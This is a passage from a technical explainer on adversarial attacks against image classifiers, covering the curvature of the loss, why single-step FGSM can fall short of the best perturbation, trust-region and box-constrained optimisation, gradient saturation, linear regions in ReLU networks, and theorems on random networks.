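The problem is milder in the overshoot example. The second pixel reaches its limit after five steps, but the first can't stop at 0.125 because every step moves it by 0.1. It alternates between 0.1 and 0.2, so the gain alternates between 0.31 and 0.29. A smaller step size would bring the gain closer to 0.3125.

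### The best perturbation in an ℓ2 ball

With an ℓ2 budget, there is an exact way to maximise the quadratic approximation, whatever H looks like. Optimisation researchers know this as the trust-region subproblem, because many algorithms repeatedly optimise a quadratic model within a radius where they trust it. Salahi, Taati and Wolkowicz (2015), in *Local Nonglobal Minima for Solving Large Scale Extended Trust Region Subproblems*, state the conditions for minimising a quadratic. Reversing the signs turns them into conditions for an attack. A perturbation δ of length at most ε is the best one if and only if some number ν satisfies

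(νI − H)δ = g, with ν ≥ λmax(H) and ν ≥ 0

and δ uses the whole budget unless ν = 0. I is the identity matrix, and λmax(H) is the largest eigenvalue of H, which equals the largest curvature along any direction of unit length.

Rearranging the equation gives g + Hδ = νδ, where the left side is the gradient of the quadratic at the perturbed image. At the best point on the surface of the ball, the gradient therefore points directly away from the original image (or vanishes), so moving along the surface does not increase the quadratic to first order. Requiring ν ≥ λmax(H) rules out points that satisfy this equation but are not the best perturbation.

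If H = 0, the solution is g/ν, the ordinary gradient step. Otherwise, the solution divides the component of g along each eigenvector of H by ν − λᵢ, where λᵢ is the corresponding eigenvalue. This divisor is smaller in directions where the loss curves upwards, so the best perturbation is tilted from the gradient towards those directions. On the wrong-corner surface with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, ν is about 4.73 and the best perturbation is about (0.43, −0.26), for a gain of 0.74. The plain gradient step, (0.45, 0.22), gains only 0.16.

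If ν = 0, all the slopes are zero at the maximum, which is possible only if the loss doesn't bend upwards in any direction. If it does bend upwards in some direction, a point with zero slopes is a minimum or a saddle. On the wrong-corner surface, the slopes are zero at (0.125, 0.25), a saddle with a gain of 0.125. Because such a point may not be a maximum, there is reason for caution about methods such as the attack in *Hessian-Free Second-Order Adversarial Examples for Adversarial Learning* (2022), which finds its search direction by setting the quadratic's derivative to zero.

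Optimisers call it the hard case when g has no component along the directions of largest curvature. For example, let g = (1, 0), let the second-order term be 2δ₂², and let the ℓ2 budget be 0.5. The gradient step goes to (0.5, 0) and gains 0.5. Moving the second pixel as well, in either direction, leads to (0.25, ±0.43) and gains 0.625. As *Hölderian error bounds and Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality for the trust region subproblem* (2019) notes, the optimum in the hard case need not be unique. PGD started at the original image never reaches either optimum, because the second pixel's slope is zero until that pixel moves. A random start shifts the second pixel slightly, and the gradient then moves it further in the same direction.

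### Why an ℓ∞ budget makes the problem hard

The ℓ2 ball has one constraint and therefore one unknown multiplier, ν. An ℓ∞ budget constrains each pixel separately, so the permitted set is a box. Finding the best perturbation requires working out which pixels belong at their upper limit, which at their lower limit and which in between. Hladík, Černý and Rada (2019), in *A new polynomially solvable class of quadratic optimization problems with box constraints*, describe the direct method of checking all 3ⁿ combinations, a number with 1,466 digits for a CIFAR-10 image.

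There is probably no efficient general method. The problem is easy if the loss doesn't curve upwards in any direction, because any local maximum is then also a global one. Hladík and colleagues recall that a single direction of upward curvature is enough to make the problem NP-hard. Settling for a local optimum doesn't help much in theory. *On Exact and Inexact RLT and SDP-RLT Relaxations of Quadratic Programs* (2023) notes that even approximating one is NP-hard.

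These results concern worst-case matrices, and the problem may be much easier for the Hessians of real networks. Hladík and colleagues prove that it can be solved in polynomial time if the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature, stays fixed as n grows. This result is mostly of theoretical use, because for rank r their bound on the number of linear programs is proportional to n^(2r+1), which is already about 29 billion for 3,072 pixel values and a rank of one.

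Researchers who want a guarantee can enlarge the permitted set until the problem becomes tractable. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) replaces the box with the smallest ℓ2 ball that contains it, which has a radius of ε√d for d pixel values. Because the ball contains the box, the best gain in the ball is an upper bound on what an ℓ∞ attack could achieve under the quadratic approximation. In the wrong-corner example, the bound is 1.32, which is close to the true maximum of 1.25 because there are only two pixels. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the ball has a radius of 1.74, so it includes perturbations that change a single value by more than the entire range from black to white.

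Another option is to keep the shape of the box but let the algorithm exceed the budget ε by a limited factor γ. Awasthi, Dutta and Vijayaraghavan (2019), in *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization*, ask for an algorithm that either finds an adversarial example within γε or proves that none exists within ε. If the classifier's score is a linear function of the image, an efficient algorithm achieves γ = 1, which is consistent with FGSM being exact in that case. For quadratic scores, their efficient method of training robust classifiers loses a factor of order √(log n) in the budget. They also prove, under standard computational hardness assumptions, that any efficient training algorithm that outputs a classifier with a quadratic score must lose a factor that grows with n.

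### How far FGSM can fall short

Even without knowing the best perturbation, one can limit how much better it could be than FGSM. Let E be the largest error of the linear approximation anywhere within the budget, so that L(x + δ) differs from L(x) + gᵀδ by at most E for every permitted δ. Write δ_F for the FGSM step and δ* for the best perturbation. Then

L(x + δ*) ≤ L(x) + gᵀδ* + E ≤ L(x) + gᵀδ_F + E ≤ L(x + δ_F) + 2E

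The outer two inequalities follow from the definition of E. The middle one holds because FGSM maximises gᵀδ over the budget. FGSM therefore falls short of the attainable gain by at most 2E. The argument works for any norm, provided the attacker uses the matching single step, and it requires the loss to be smooth only at x.

In the wrong-corner example, the neglected term 4δ₁δ₂ reaches a size of 1 in the corners, so E = 1. The shortfall is 1.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, within the limit of 2E = 2. If the gradient were a hundred times smaller and the curvature unchanged, the shortfall would be 1.995. FGSM's shortfall approaches the limit as the gradient shrinks relative to the curvature, so no smaller multiple of E would work in general.

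Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure local linearity with the same quantity E, which they call γ(ε, x). They prove that a perturbation δ can change the loss by at most |gᵀδ| + E, so the attainable gain is at most ε‖g‖₁ + E. The realised gain of FGSM is at least ε‖g‖₁ − E, so both gains lie within E of the forecast ε‖g‖₁. When E is small, the forecast is therefore accurate and FGSM achieves close to the largest attainable gain.

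However, finding E for a real network requires another search for a maximum over the whole box. Qin and colleagues estimate E with 50 gradient steps. If that search misses the maximum, the estimate is too low, and doubling it does not give a guaranteed bound.

A limit on curvature turns the argument into a formula. Suppose the gradient is β-Lipschitz, which means that it never changes by more than β times the distance moved, with both measured in the ℓ2 norm. A fraction t of the way along a perturbation, the true slope in the direction of travel differs from the original slope by at most βt‖δ‖₂². Adding up these differences from t = 0 to t = 1 gives a total error of at most β‖δ‖₂²/2. An ℓ2 budget limits ‖δ‖₂ to ε, and an ℓ∞ budget limits it to ε√d. Therefore

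E ≤ βε²/2 for an ℓ2 budget, and E ≤ βε²d/2 for an ℓ∞ budget

The shortfall of the single step is at most twice as large, βε² for ℓ2 attacks and βε²d for ℓ∞ attacks. These bounds give the constant for the rule that halving ε cuts the possible shortfall to a quarter. At the standard CIFAR-10 budgets, the shortfall is at most 0.25β for ℓ2 attacks with ε = 0.5 and about 3.0β for ℓ∞ attacks with ε = 8/255. To guarantee a shortfall of no more than 0.1, β would have to be below 0.4 for the ℓ2 attacks and below about 0.033 for the ℓ∞ attacks.

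The factor d accounts for the worst case, in which the direction of strongest curvature changes every pixel by the same amount. This happens in the wrong-corner example, where the loss bends most strongly along (1, −1) and (1, 1). There β is 4, and the formula gives E ≤ 1, which equals the true E. In the overshoot example, the loss curves along only one of the two pixels. With β equal to 8, the formula gives E ≤ 2, although the true E is again 1.

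The same reasoning covers an attacker who maximises the quadratic approximation instead of the linear one. The shortfall is then at most twice the worst error of the quadratic. *Second Order Optimization for Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability* (Tsiligkaridis and Roberts, 2020) bounds this shortfall by a sum of three terms, which involve the gradient, the Hessian and the third derivatives respectively. Only the last term, ε³M/3, is necessary, where M limits the size of the third derivatives, because the quadratic's error is at most ε³M/6 and the shortfall is at most twice that. The other two terms shrink only in proportion to ε and ε², so they make the quadratic attack look much less reliable for small budgets than it is. The result assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum of the quadratic, which is hard for an ℓ∞ budget.

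### Curvature and the smallest fooling perturbation

So far the budget has been fixed and the question was how much loss an attacker can add. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turn the question round and ask how large a perturbation has to be to fool the classifier. They consider two classes, where the prediction becomes wrong once the loss passes log 2. Let c be the rise in loss needed to get there, λ the largest eigenvalue of H, which they assume isn't negative, and u the eigenvector of unit length that belongs to it. Their Theorem 1 places the ℓ2 length of the smallest fooling perturbation r* between two bounds:

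(‖g‖/λ) · (√(1 + 2λc/‖g‖²) − 1) ≤ ‖r*‖ ≤ (|gᵀu|/λ) · (√(1 + 2λc/(gᵀu)²) − 1)

All norms here are ℓ2 norms, and the theorem takes the quadratic approximation as exact. Both halves have short proofs:

1. A perturbation of length a adds at most ‖g‖a from the gradient term and at most ½λa² from the Hessian term. It can't fool the classifier unless these add up to at least c. Solving ‖g‖a + ½λa² = c for a gives the lower bound.
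2. Moving a distance a along u, in whichever direction the loss rises, adds exactly |gᵀu|a + ½λa². This reaches c at the upper bound, so a fooling perturbation of that length exists.

Suppose ‖g‖ = c = 1. Without curvature, the lower bound is c/‖g‖ = 1, the distance at which a linear loss would cross the threshold. With λ = 4, it drops to (1/4)(√9 − 1) = 0.5. If |gᵀu| = 0.5, the upper bound is 0.59, so the smallest fooling perturbation has a length between 0.5 and 0.59. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give a simpler lower bound, c/‖g‖ − 2λc²/‖g‖³, but it is useful only when the curvature is small, and with λ = 4 it is −7.

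The bounds coincide when the gradient points along u. The best perturbation is then a plain gradient step, and curvature shortens the distance without changing the direction. The researchers found that the gradient and u tend to align in trained networks, which makes the bounds fairly tight.

The theorem also shows the limits of penalising the gradient alone. If λ stays at 4 and the gradient shrinks from 1 to 0, the lower bound rises only from 0.5 to √(2c/λ) ≈ 0.71, whereas for a linear loss it would grow without limit. A network can therefore have an almost flat loss at an image and still be easy to fool, because the loss steepens as the image changes.

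The theorem shows that, among losses with the same value and gradient at the image, those that bend upwards more strongly need a smaller perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present this as contrary to Goodfellow and colleagues' view that networks are fragile because they are too linear. The two claims only seem to conflict, because Goodfellow's point was that a linear loss is easy to raise when its gradient is steep, whereas the theorem holds the gradient fixed.

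Only upward curvature appears in the bounds. On the wrong-corner surface, H has eigenvalues of 4 and −4. FGSM fails because of the negative eigenvalue, while a better attack can use the positive one to succeed. Downward curvature along the FGSM direction can thus protect a network from FGSM without protecting it from attacks in other directions.

With K > 2 classes, no single loss value separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. The lower bound holds when c is the gap between the loss at the original input and log 2, and the upper bound holds when c is the gap between that loss and log K.

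### Where the quadratic model stops being reliable

Cross-entropy can't fall below zero, but a parabola that bends downwards eventually does. In the overshoot and wrong-corner examples, FGSM lowered the loss by 0.25. The cat photo's loss is only 0.143, so it couldn't fall that far, and the true loss would have to level off before the end of the step. Teymourian and colleagues limit their step length for a related reason. They regard the quadratic approximation as unreliable for large steps.

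Confident predictions lead to errors in the other direction. Ma and colleagues work this out for logistic regression. If p is the probability of the correct class, the gradient is proportional to 1 − p and the Hessian to p(1 − p), and both are close to zero when the model is nearly certain. Suppose the score is 8 in favour of the correct class and the budget allows FGSM to lower it by 10. The linear term predicts a gain of 0.0034 and the quadratic term adds 0.017, but the loss actually rises by 2.13. The quadratic approximation is about a hundred times too low even though the loss is perfectly smooth. (FGSM still picks the best perturbation here, so only the forecast fails.)

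H describes the curvature at the original image, but the gain depends on the curvature along the path to the altered image. Ma and colleagues point out that the second-order formula becomes exact if one takes the Hessian at a suitable point between the two images, but nobody knows in advance where that point is. A bound that holds throughout a neighbourhood has to allow for the largest curvature anywhere in it. *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (2020) accordingly relates robustness to the largest norm of the Hessian within a ball around the original image.

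Some loss surfaces bend too many times for any quadratic to fit, because along a straight line a quadratic can switch between rising and falling only once. Teymourian and colleagues moved test images along the FGSM direction for a network that single-step training had damaged. Accuracy was low at −6/255, high at −2/255, low again at 2/255 and high at 6/255, a pattern that would take at least two such switches.

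In a ReLU network, the logits are piecewise linear functions of the image, so the Hessian of each logit is zero almost everywhere, however sharply the slope changes where two pieces meet. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues therefore avoid an extremely small h when they compute Hv from two gradients. A larger h includes the changes in slope between the two points, but the measured curvature then depends on the choice of h.

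## Curvature in networks of ReLU units with a softmax loss

Between the kinks where a ReLU unit switches on or off, the loss can curve only because of the softmax and logarithm that turn logits into a loss. This curvature has a simple formula and is never negative in any direction, which rules out some, but not all, of the ways a single step can fail.

### Why the loss can't bend downwards between kinks

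A ReLU unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches between these states, every layer is an affine function of the layer before it, so the logits are an affine function of the image. A linear region is a set of images on which the network computes one such function. A region may contain several patterns of active units, but *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) proves that most patterns have their own gradient, so the number of patterns is usually close to the number of linear regions.

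Let J be the matrix of logit slopes, with one row per class and one column per pixel value. Within a linear region, a perturbation δ changes the logits by exactly Jδ. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss twice gives

H = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J + Σₖ (pₖ − yₖ)Hₖ

Here p is the list of softmax probabilities, diag(p) is the matrix with those probabilities on its diagonal, yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and Hₖ is the Hessian of logit k. Each Hₖ is zero except at the kinks, which take up no volume in the space of images, so only the first term remains at almost every image. *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (Yao, Gholami and colleagues, 2018) proves this for networks of convolutional and fully connected ReLU layers. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace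 and colleagues, 2019) uses the formula to find the Hessian's eigenvectors for a 50-layer ImageNet network in about four seconds, without storing the matrix.

To see the sign of the curvature along a direction v, let u = Jv, which lists how fast each logit changes along v. Then

vᵀHv = Σₖ pₖuₖ² − (Σₖ pₖuₖ)²

This is the variance of the rates uₖ, weighted by the softmax probabilities, so it is never negative. The cat photo had probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016 for cat, dog and car. If the cat logit falls at a rate of 1, the dog logit rises at a rate of 1 and the car logit does not change, the curvature is 0.42. It would be zero only if all the logits moved at the same rate, which would change neither the probabilities nor the loss. For the same reason, at most K − 1 independent directions have any curvature, or nine out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10.

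A function that never bends downwards lies on or above its tangent. If x and x + δ are in the same linear region, then

gᵀδ ≤ L(x + δ) − L(x) ≤ gᵀδ + R²/8

where R is the gap between the largest and the smallest change in any logit. (The upper bound holds because numbers that span a range R have a variance of at most R²/4.) The linear forecast is therefore a lower bound on the realised gain, and an FGSM step that stays in one linear region raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₁. All three curved surfaces in the earlier two-pixel table bend downwards in some direction, so none of them can occur within a linear region.

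If the whole permitted box lies in one linear region, the loss also reaches its maximum at a corner of the box. FGSM therefore moves every pixel by the correct amount, ε, but may move some of them in the wrong direction.

### Measuring curvature across kinks

Yao and colleagues call the attacker's problem "saddle-free" almost everywhere, but they warn that the network is still not convex. The loss can turn downwards at a kink even if its second derivative is positive everywhere else. Suppose a two-class network's margin, the correct logit minus the other one, starts at 2 and falls at a rate of 4 along the FGSM step. A quarter of the way along, a unit switches on and the margin starts rising at the same rate:

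s(t) = 2 − 4t + 8 ReLU(t − 0.25)

The loss rises from 0.127 to 0.313 at the kink and then falls to 0.018 at the end of the step. FGSM overshoots the peak, and the network assigns the correct class a higher probability than it did before the attack.

The Hessian at the original image does not show this, since the second derivative of the loss along the step is 1.68 there. Estimating the curvature from the change in slope between the image and a point a distance h along the step gives 2.25 for h = 0.2, which stops short of the kink, and −0.55 for h = 1, which covers the whole step. Only the estimate with h = 1 has the right sign for a full step, so h should be comparable to the distance the attack covers. Like Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, Tsiligkaridis and Roberts prefer a relatively large h.

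A network with smooth activations has no kinks, but its logits generally have nonzero Hessians. The second term in the formula for H can then outweigh the first, so the loss can bend downwards at ordinary images too.

In *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020) counted how many units switch in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. An FGSM step of 8/255 switched 7.73% of the ReLU units and 20.60% of the max-pooling units, which also have kinks because they output the largest of several values.

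They then retried the images on which the plain attacks had failed, computing the gradient as if each ReLU were a softplus, which is a ReLU with its corner rounded off, and smoothing the max pooling in a similar way. This gradient partly accounts for units that are close to switching. With a budget of 4/255, the change lowered one network's accuracy under FGSM from 49.74% to 39.69% on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. But five of the eight networks lost less than two points, and the results for PGD moved by less than half a point. PGD probably needs the correction less because fewer units switch during each of its small steps.

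### Two classes: a poor forecast of the best perturbation

Now suppose there are no kinks, and FGSM lowers a two-class margin s from 2 to −2. The loss is log(1 + e^(−s)), as in logistic regression, so FGSM still finds the best perturbation. The linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.48 and the quadratic approximation predicts 1.32, but it rises by 2.0.

If w is the gradient of the margin, the Hessian is p(1 − p)wwᵀ, so all the curvature lies along w, the same line as the loss gradient. The curvature makes the step about four times as strong as the first-order prediction, but it doesn't make any other step better than this one.

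### Three classes: a fair forecast of the wrong perturbation

With three classes, FGSM can miss a highly effective perturbation even if the logits are linear. For example, suppose a classifier of two-pixel images gives dog and car logits that are both 2 below the cat logit. A perturbation δ raises the dog logit relative to the cat logit by aᵀδ, with a = (4, −3), and the car logit relative to the cat logit by bᵀδ, with b = (−3, 4). The budget is ε = 1.

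Dog and car each have a probability of 0.107, so the gradient is 0.107(a + b) = (0.107, 0.107). Their two terms point in nearly opposite directions and mostly cancel, leaving a small gradient that favours both classes equally. FGSM follows this gradient to (1, 1).

| Perturbation | Dog minus cat | Car minus cat | Predicted gain | Realised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
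| (1, −1) | 5 | −9 | 0 | 4.77 |
| (−1, 1) | −9 | 5 | 0 | 4.77 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −3 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

After the FGSM step, the classifier still predicts "cat". The perturbation (1, −1) favors "dog" at the expense of "car", making "dog" the predicted class by a wide margin and raising the loss about fifteen times as much as the FGSM step does. No permitted perturbation raises the loss more, since the maximum must be at a corner.

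The first-order approximation is fairly accurate for the FGSM step, along which the loss is almost linear. For unit-length directions, the curvature is 0.08 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 5.2 along the diagonal through (1, −1). The gradient has no component along the second diagonal, which is the hard case of the trust-region problem. FGSM fails here even though the loss curves upwards in every direction. On the earlier wrong-corner surface, it failed because the loss curved downwards along its step.

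PGD also fails if it starts exactly at the image. The dog and car probabilities stay equal along the diagonal, so both slopes stay positive and PGD ends at (1, 1). A random start usually avoids this. If the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.041, the dog's probability is more than 4/3 of the car's, the second pixel's slope turns negative, and PGD moves toward (1, −1). If the second pixel exceeds the first by the same margin, PGD moves toward (−1, 1). About 96% of uniformly random starts in the box are far enough off the diagonal.

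A single step also works if the attacker chooses one rival class and maximises its lead over the correct class. The gradient of the dog's lead is a, and its signs give the step direction (1, −1). In a purely linear model, each lead is a linear function of the image, so one signed step finds its largest possible value, and K − 1 such steps, one for each rival, determine whether any permitted perturbation changes the prediction.

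*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) uses the same idea of trying every rival class in turn in a multi-step attack called MultiTargeted. It proves that, with enough restarts, the attack finds the optimum if the set of logits the attacker can reach is convex, as in a linear model. In tests with equal computation on three MNIST networks, MultiTargeted did better on the smallest and most nearly linear network, but using a single loss with more random starts worked better on the less linear ones.

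A theorem by Singla and colleagues suggests that this kind of failure should be rare for confident predictions among many classes. Suppose each of the K − 1 incorrect classes has the same tiny probability q. The matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ then has one eigenvalue of about Kq, while its other nonzero eigenvalues are only q. The large eigenvalue corresponds to the direction in which the logits of all the incorrect classes rise together relative to that of the correct class. This is also the direction of the gradient, and with 1,000 classes it dominates the curvature, so the situation resembles the two-class case. The theorem does not apply to the three-class example because that example has only two incorrect classes and J magnifies the difference between them.

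They tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images by maximising the linear and the quadratic approximation, each with a penalty on the perturbation's squared length. The two resulting perturbations pointed in almost the same direction when the network was confident and in clearly different directions when it was not. The agreement on confident predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because the choice of penalty could explain it. With that penalty, the quadratic solution divides the gradient's component along each eigenvector by λmax + 20 − λᵢ. For a confident prediction, the eigenvalues may all be small compared with 20. The divisors would then be nearly equal, and the two perturbations would agree whatever the directions of the eigenvectors.

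### Saturation

As the correct class's probability approaches 1, the gradient Jᵀ(p − y) and the Hessian both shrink towards zero, as in logistic regression. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so this wouldn't affect it in exact arithmetic, but a computer can round small entries to zero, which loses their signs.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds the others by about 17. The entry p_y − 1 then becomes zero, so the gradient loses the part that would lower the correct logit and keeps only the part that raises the other logits. At a gap of roughly 90 to 100, the other classes' probabilities also round to zero, so the whole gradient is zero and FGSM returns the original image. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, 2025) also identifies underflow and rounding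 as the main sources of error in attacks on the cross-entropy loss.

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner attacked defensive distillation, a defence that divides the logits by a constant T during training but not afterwards, which leaves them T times larger. FGSM at first failed against these networks because the gradients were almost always zero, even though the networks were not robust.

Saturation also affects networks that were not designed to resist attacks. Lee and Chandrakasan found that many of the images on which FGSM failed had a loss below 10⁻⁸. They retried the failed images with a different loss, which pushes them towards the second most likely class. The loss for that class is large enough to give a usable gradient. The table shows accuracy at 4/255 for four networks they trained without explicit regularisation.

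| Network and dataset | No attack | FGSM | FGSM, then new target | PGD | PGD, then new target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 84.75% | 19.50% | 10.79% | 2.55% | 1.68% |
| The same with batch normalisation | 87.09% | 28.66% | 9.93% | 6.26% | 0.10% |
| Wide residual, CIFAR-10 | 91.65% | 21.90% | 11.34% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Wide residual, TinyImageNet | 57.24% | 19.78% | 3.36% | 2.02% | 0.40% |

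Not all of the improvement for FGSM comes from fixing saturation. The combined attack gets two attempts at each image, while plain FGSM gets one. The PGD comparison evens this out by giving the plain attack extra random starts. The new target also removes the cancellation between rival classes in the three-class example, which is unrelated to rounding. But saturation does seem to play a part. Weight decay limits the size of the logits, and when the small network was trained with it, the new target lowered accuracy under FGSM by 4.48 points instead of 8.71.

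Dividing the logits by a constant before computing the loss also restores the gradient, but Lee and Chandrakasan found that it usually worked less well than changing the target. The three-class example suggests why. Suppose dog's logit is 2 below cat's and car's is 3 below. Dog then has 2.7 times car's probability, which makes the second pixel's slope negative, so FGSM moves to (1, −1) and succeeds. Dividing the logits by 10 reduces the ratio to 1.1, which makes the slope positive, so FGSM moves to (1, 1) and fails. Dividing by a large constant gives all rivals nearly equal weight in the gradient, including those that the attacker should ignore.

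*Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) multiplied a model's logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 and found that the model's accuracy under PGD changed markedly. Yu derived a scaling factor that minimises rounding error, and reported that the resulting loss gave stronger attacks than plain cross-entropy or several losses based on logit differences on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

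Attacks that work directly on differences between logits avoid the softmax, so a confident prediction doesn't shrink their gradients. The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) works this way, and the paper proves that multiplying all the logits by a positive constant or adding a constant to them doesn't change the perturbation the attack finds. Croce and Hein point out that Carlini and Wagner's logit-difference loss does scale with the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too.

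### Counting linear regions along the FGSM step

Goodfellow and colleagues had explained adversarial examples by the near-linearity of networks. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested this by finding every kink on the straight line between an image and its FGSM version. Their method works through the network one layer at a time:

1. Along a segment on which the earlier layers are affine, each ReLU unit's input is a linear function of the distance travelled, so it crosses zero at most once.
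2. Solve for each crossing point, and cut the segment there.
3. Pass the shorter segments on to the next layer, and repeat.

The result is an exact list of pieces on which the network is affine. If the linear explanation needed an image and its adversarial version to share one linear region, there should be only one piece. They found many. They also compared the number of pieces per unit of distance with the number along a random direction. These are the median ratios of FGSM to random, for networks with ordinary training, PGD training and DiffAI, a method that trains a network for provable robustness:

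| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.36 | 1.78 |
| PGD | 1.22 | 1.84 |
| DiffAI | 0.98 | 1.67 |

Robust training tended to reduce the number of pieces. Along FGSM directions on CIFAR-10, the ordinary network had 3.37 times as many pieces as the DiffAI network and 1.48 times as many as the PGD-trained one. But on MNIST, the ordinary network had fewer pieces than the PGD-trained one, at 0.88 times as many.

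Sotoudeh and Thakur's results refute the version of the linear explanation in which an image and its adversarial example share a linear region. They concluded that the results also falsify the explanation's fundamental assumption, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued only that networks are close to linear. The number of kinks is a poor measure of that, because the size and direction of each change in slope matter too. Suppose an FGSM step crosses 200 evenly spaced kinks, each of which changes a logit's slope by 1% of its starting value. If every change makes the slope steeper, the logit moves twice as far as predicted. If the changes go up and down at random, the typical error is about 8%. A single kink that reverses the slope halfway through the step harms the attack more than either pattern, because it returns the logit to its starting value.

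The higher count along FGSM directions may follow partly from the linear explanation. An FGSM step makes many small contributions to a unit's input add up instead of cancelling, so it tends to move the input further than a random step of the same length. A unit whose input moves further is more likely to switch.

Sotoudeh and Thakur recognised that the explanation does not require strict linearity. They therefore also compared the gradient at the image with the gradient on each piece of the line, and found an average difference of more than 250%. This is a more serious objection than the count, but a gradient can change this much without making the attack less effective. In the two-class example, the loss gradient keeps its direction and grows as the margin falls. Its average difference from the starting gradient is 319%, although the logits are linear and FGSM is optimal. If the 250% refers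 to gradients of the loss, some of it may come from the softmax. If it refers to gradients of the logits, the tangent plane describes these networks poorly. Even then, only the gradient's component along the step affects the gain, and a comparison of whole gradients includes changes in thousands of other directions.

Another of their experiments suggests that the kinks partly average out. In three convolutional networks, they followed the line from a black image to each CIFAR-10 test image. The line crossed an average of 2,583 linear regions in the smallest network and 14,065 in the largest. But an average of 92 gradients in the smallest network and 223 in the largest were enough to estimate each pixel's total contribution along the line to within 5% (excluding images that needed more than 1,000 gradients). The slopes in neighbouring regions must therefore be similar or fluctuate around a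 common trend. Still, FGSM uses only one gradient, and its step is much shorter than the line from a black image.

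## Random networks in which one gradient step provably suffices

Researchers have proved that in several kinds of network with random weights, the changes in slope at the kinks mostly cancel, so a short step along the gradient is enough to change the network's answer. These theorems describe networks before training, when their weights are still random.

All the theorems concern a network with a single output f(x), whose sign is the prediction the attacker wants to flip. The gradient here is that of f rather than of the loss, but with two classes both lie along the same line. The inputs have d entries with a typical size of 1, so the ℓ2 length of x is √d.

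### From a random linear function to ReLU networks

Suppose f(x) = wᵀx, where x has length √d and the entries of w are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/d. Then w has a length of about 1, and f(x) follows a standard normal distribution. Bringing f to zero requires moving x a distance of about |f(x)| along the gradient, so a gradient step of length 2 toward zero flips the sign of f about 95% of the time. When d = 3,072, x has a length of about 55, and the step is less than 4% of that.

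Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, extended this to ReLU networks in which every layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that the gradient stays above a fixed length everywhere near x:

1. In each layer, a constant share of the units receive inputs well above zero.
2. A short move can switch off only a few of these, a number of order log d.
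3. The units that remain active are enough to keep the gradient from becoming small.

The output is at most about √(log d) in size, so following the gradient over a distance of that order flips the output's sign. The argument controls the gradient's length but not its direction, so a single straight step might fail if the gradient changes direction along the way. The theorem therefore covers gradient descent with sufficiently small steps, which always makes progress because it keeps recomputing the gradient, but it does not cover a single-step attack.

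### The two-layer theorem

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that one step is enough for a network with one hidden layer of k units:

f(x) = (1/√k) Σₗ aₗ ψ(wₗᵀx)

Here ψ is the activation function, each weight vector wₗ has independent Gaussian entries with variance 1/d, and each aₗ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The attacker moves from x to x + η∇f(x), where η has the opposite sign to f(x). For any permitted failure probability γ, a step of ℓ2 length at most C√(log(1/γ)) flips the sign of f with probability at least 1 − γ. The constant C depends on ψ but not on d or k.

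For smooth activations, the width k must exceed a constant that depends on γ and be subexponential in d. For ReLU units, k must be at least of order d log²d and below roughly exp(d^0.24).

The proof combines three facts:

1. The output is small. Because the signs aₗ are random, the cross terms in f(x)² average to zero, which leaves an expected value of E[ψ(X)²] for a standard normal X. This is ½ for ReLU units, so f(x) has a typical size of 0.7.
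2. The gradient isn't small. Its expected squared length is about E[ψ′(X)²], which is also ½ for ReLU units because half of them are active.
3. The gradient changes little over the distance that the attacker needs.

A short lemma shows why these facts let one gradient step flip the sign of f. Suppose the attacker chooses the step that would change f by Δ if f were linear. If the gradient changes by at most 10% of its length within that distance of x, the slope along the step stays within 10% of its starting value, so the actual change in f is within 10% of Δ. For example, if f(x) = 1 and Δ = −10, the new output is between −10 and −8.

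### Bounding the second-order term

For smooth activations, the third fact comes from the Hessian of the output:

∇²f(x) = (1/√k) Σₗ aₗ ψ″(wₗᵀx) wₗwₗᵀ

Along a direction fixed in advance, each wₗwₗᵀ contributes about 1/d to the curvature. The contributions have random signs, so their sum divided by √k is also about 1/d. But the attacker's direction depends on the same weights, so the bound must hold for all directions at once. The number of distinguishable directions is exponential in d, and the largest curvature among them is about √d times the typical one, or at most order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. For a step of constant length, the second-order term is then also at most order 1/√d, while the first-order term doesn't shrink as d grows.

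The formal proof bounds the change in the gradient directly. With probability at least 1 − γ, the gradient changes within a distance R ≥ 1 by at most

20RL(√(log(k/γ)/d) + log(1/γ)/√k)

where L limits how fast ψ′ changes. This bound is very loose. With 3,072 inputs, a million hidden units, R = L = 1 and γ = 1%, it comes to 1.6, which is more than the length of the entire gradient.

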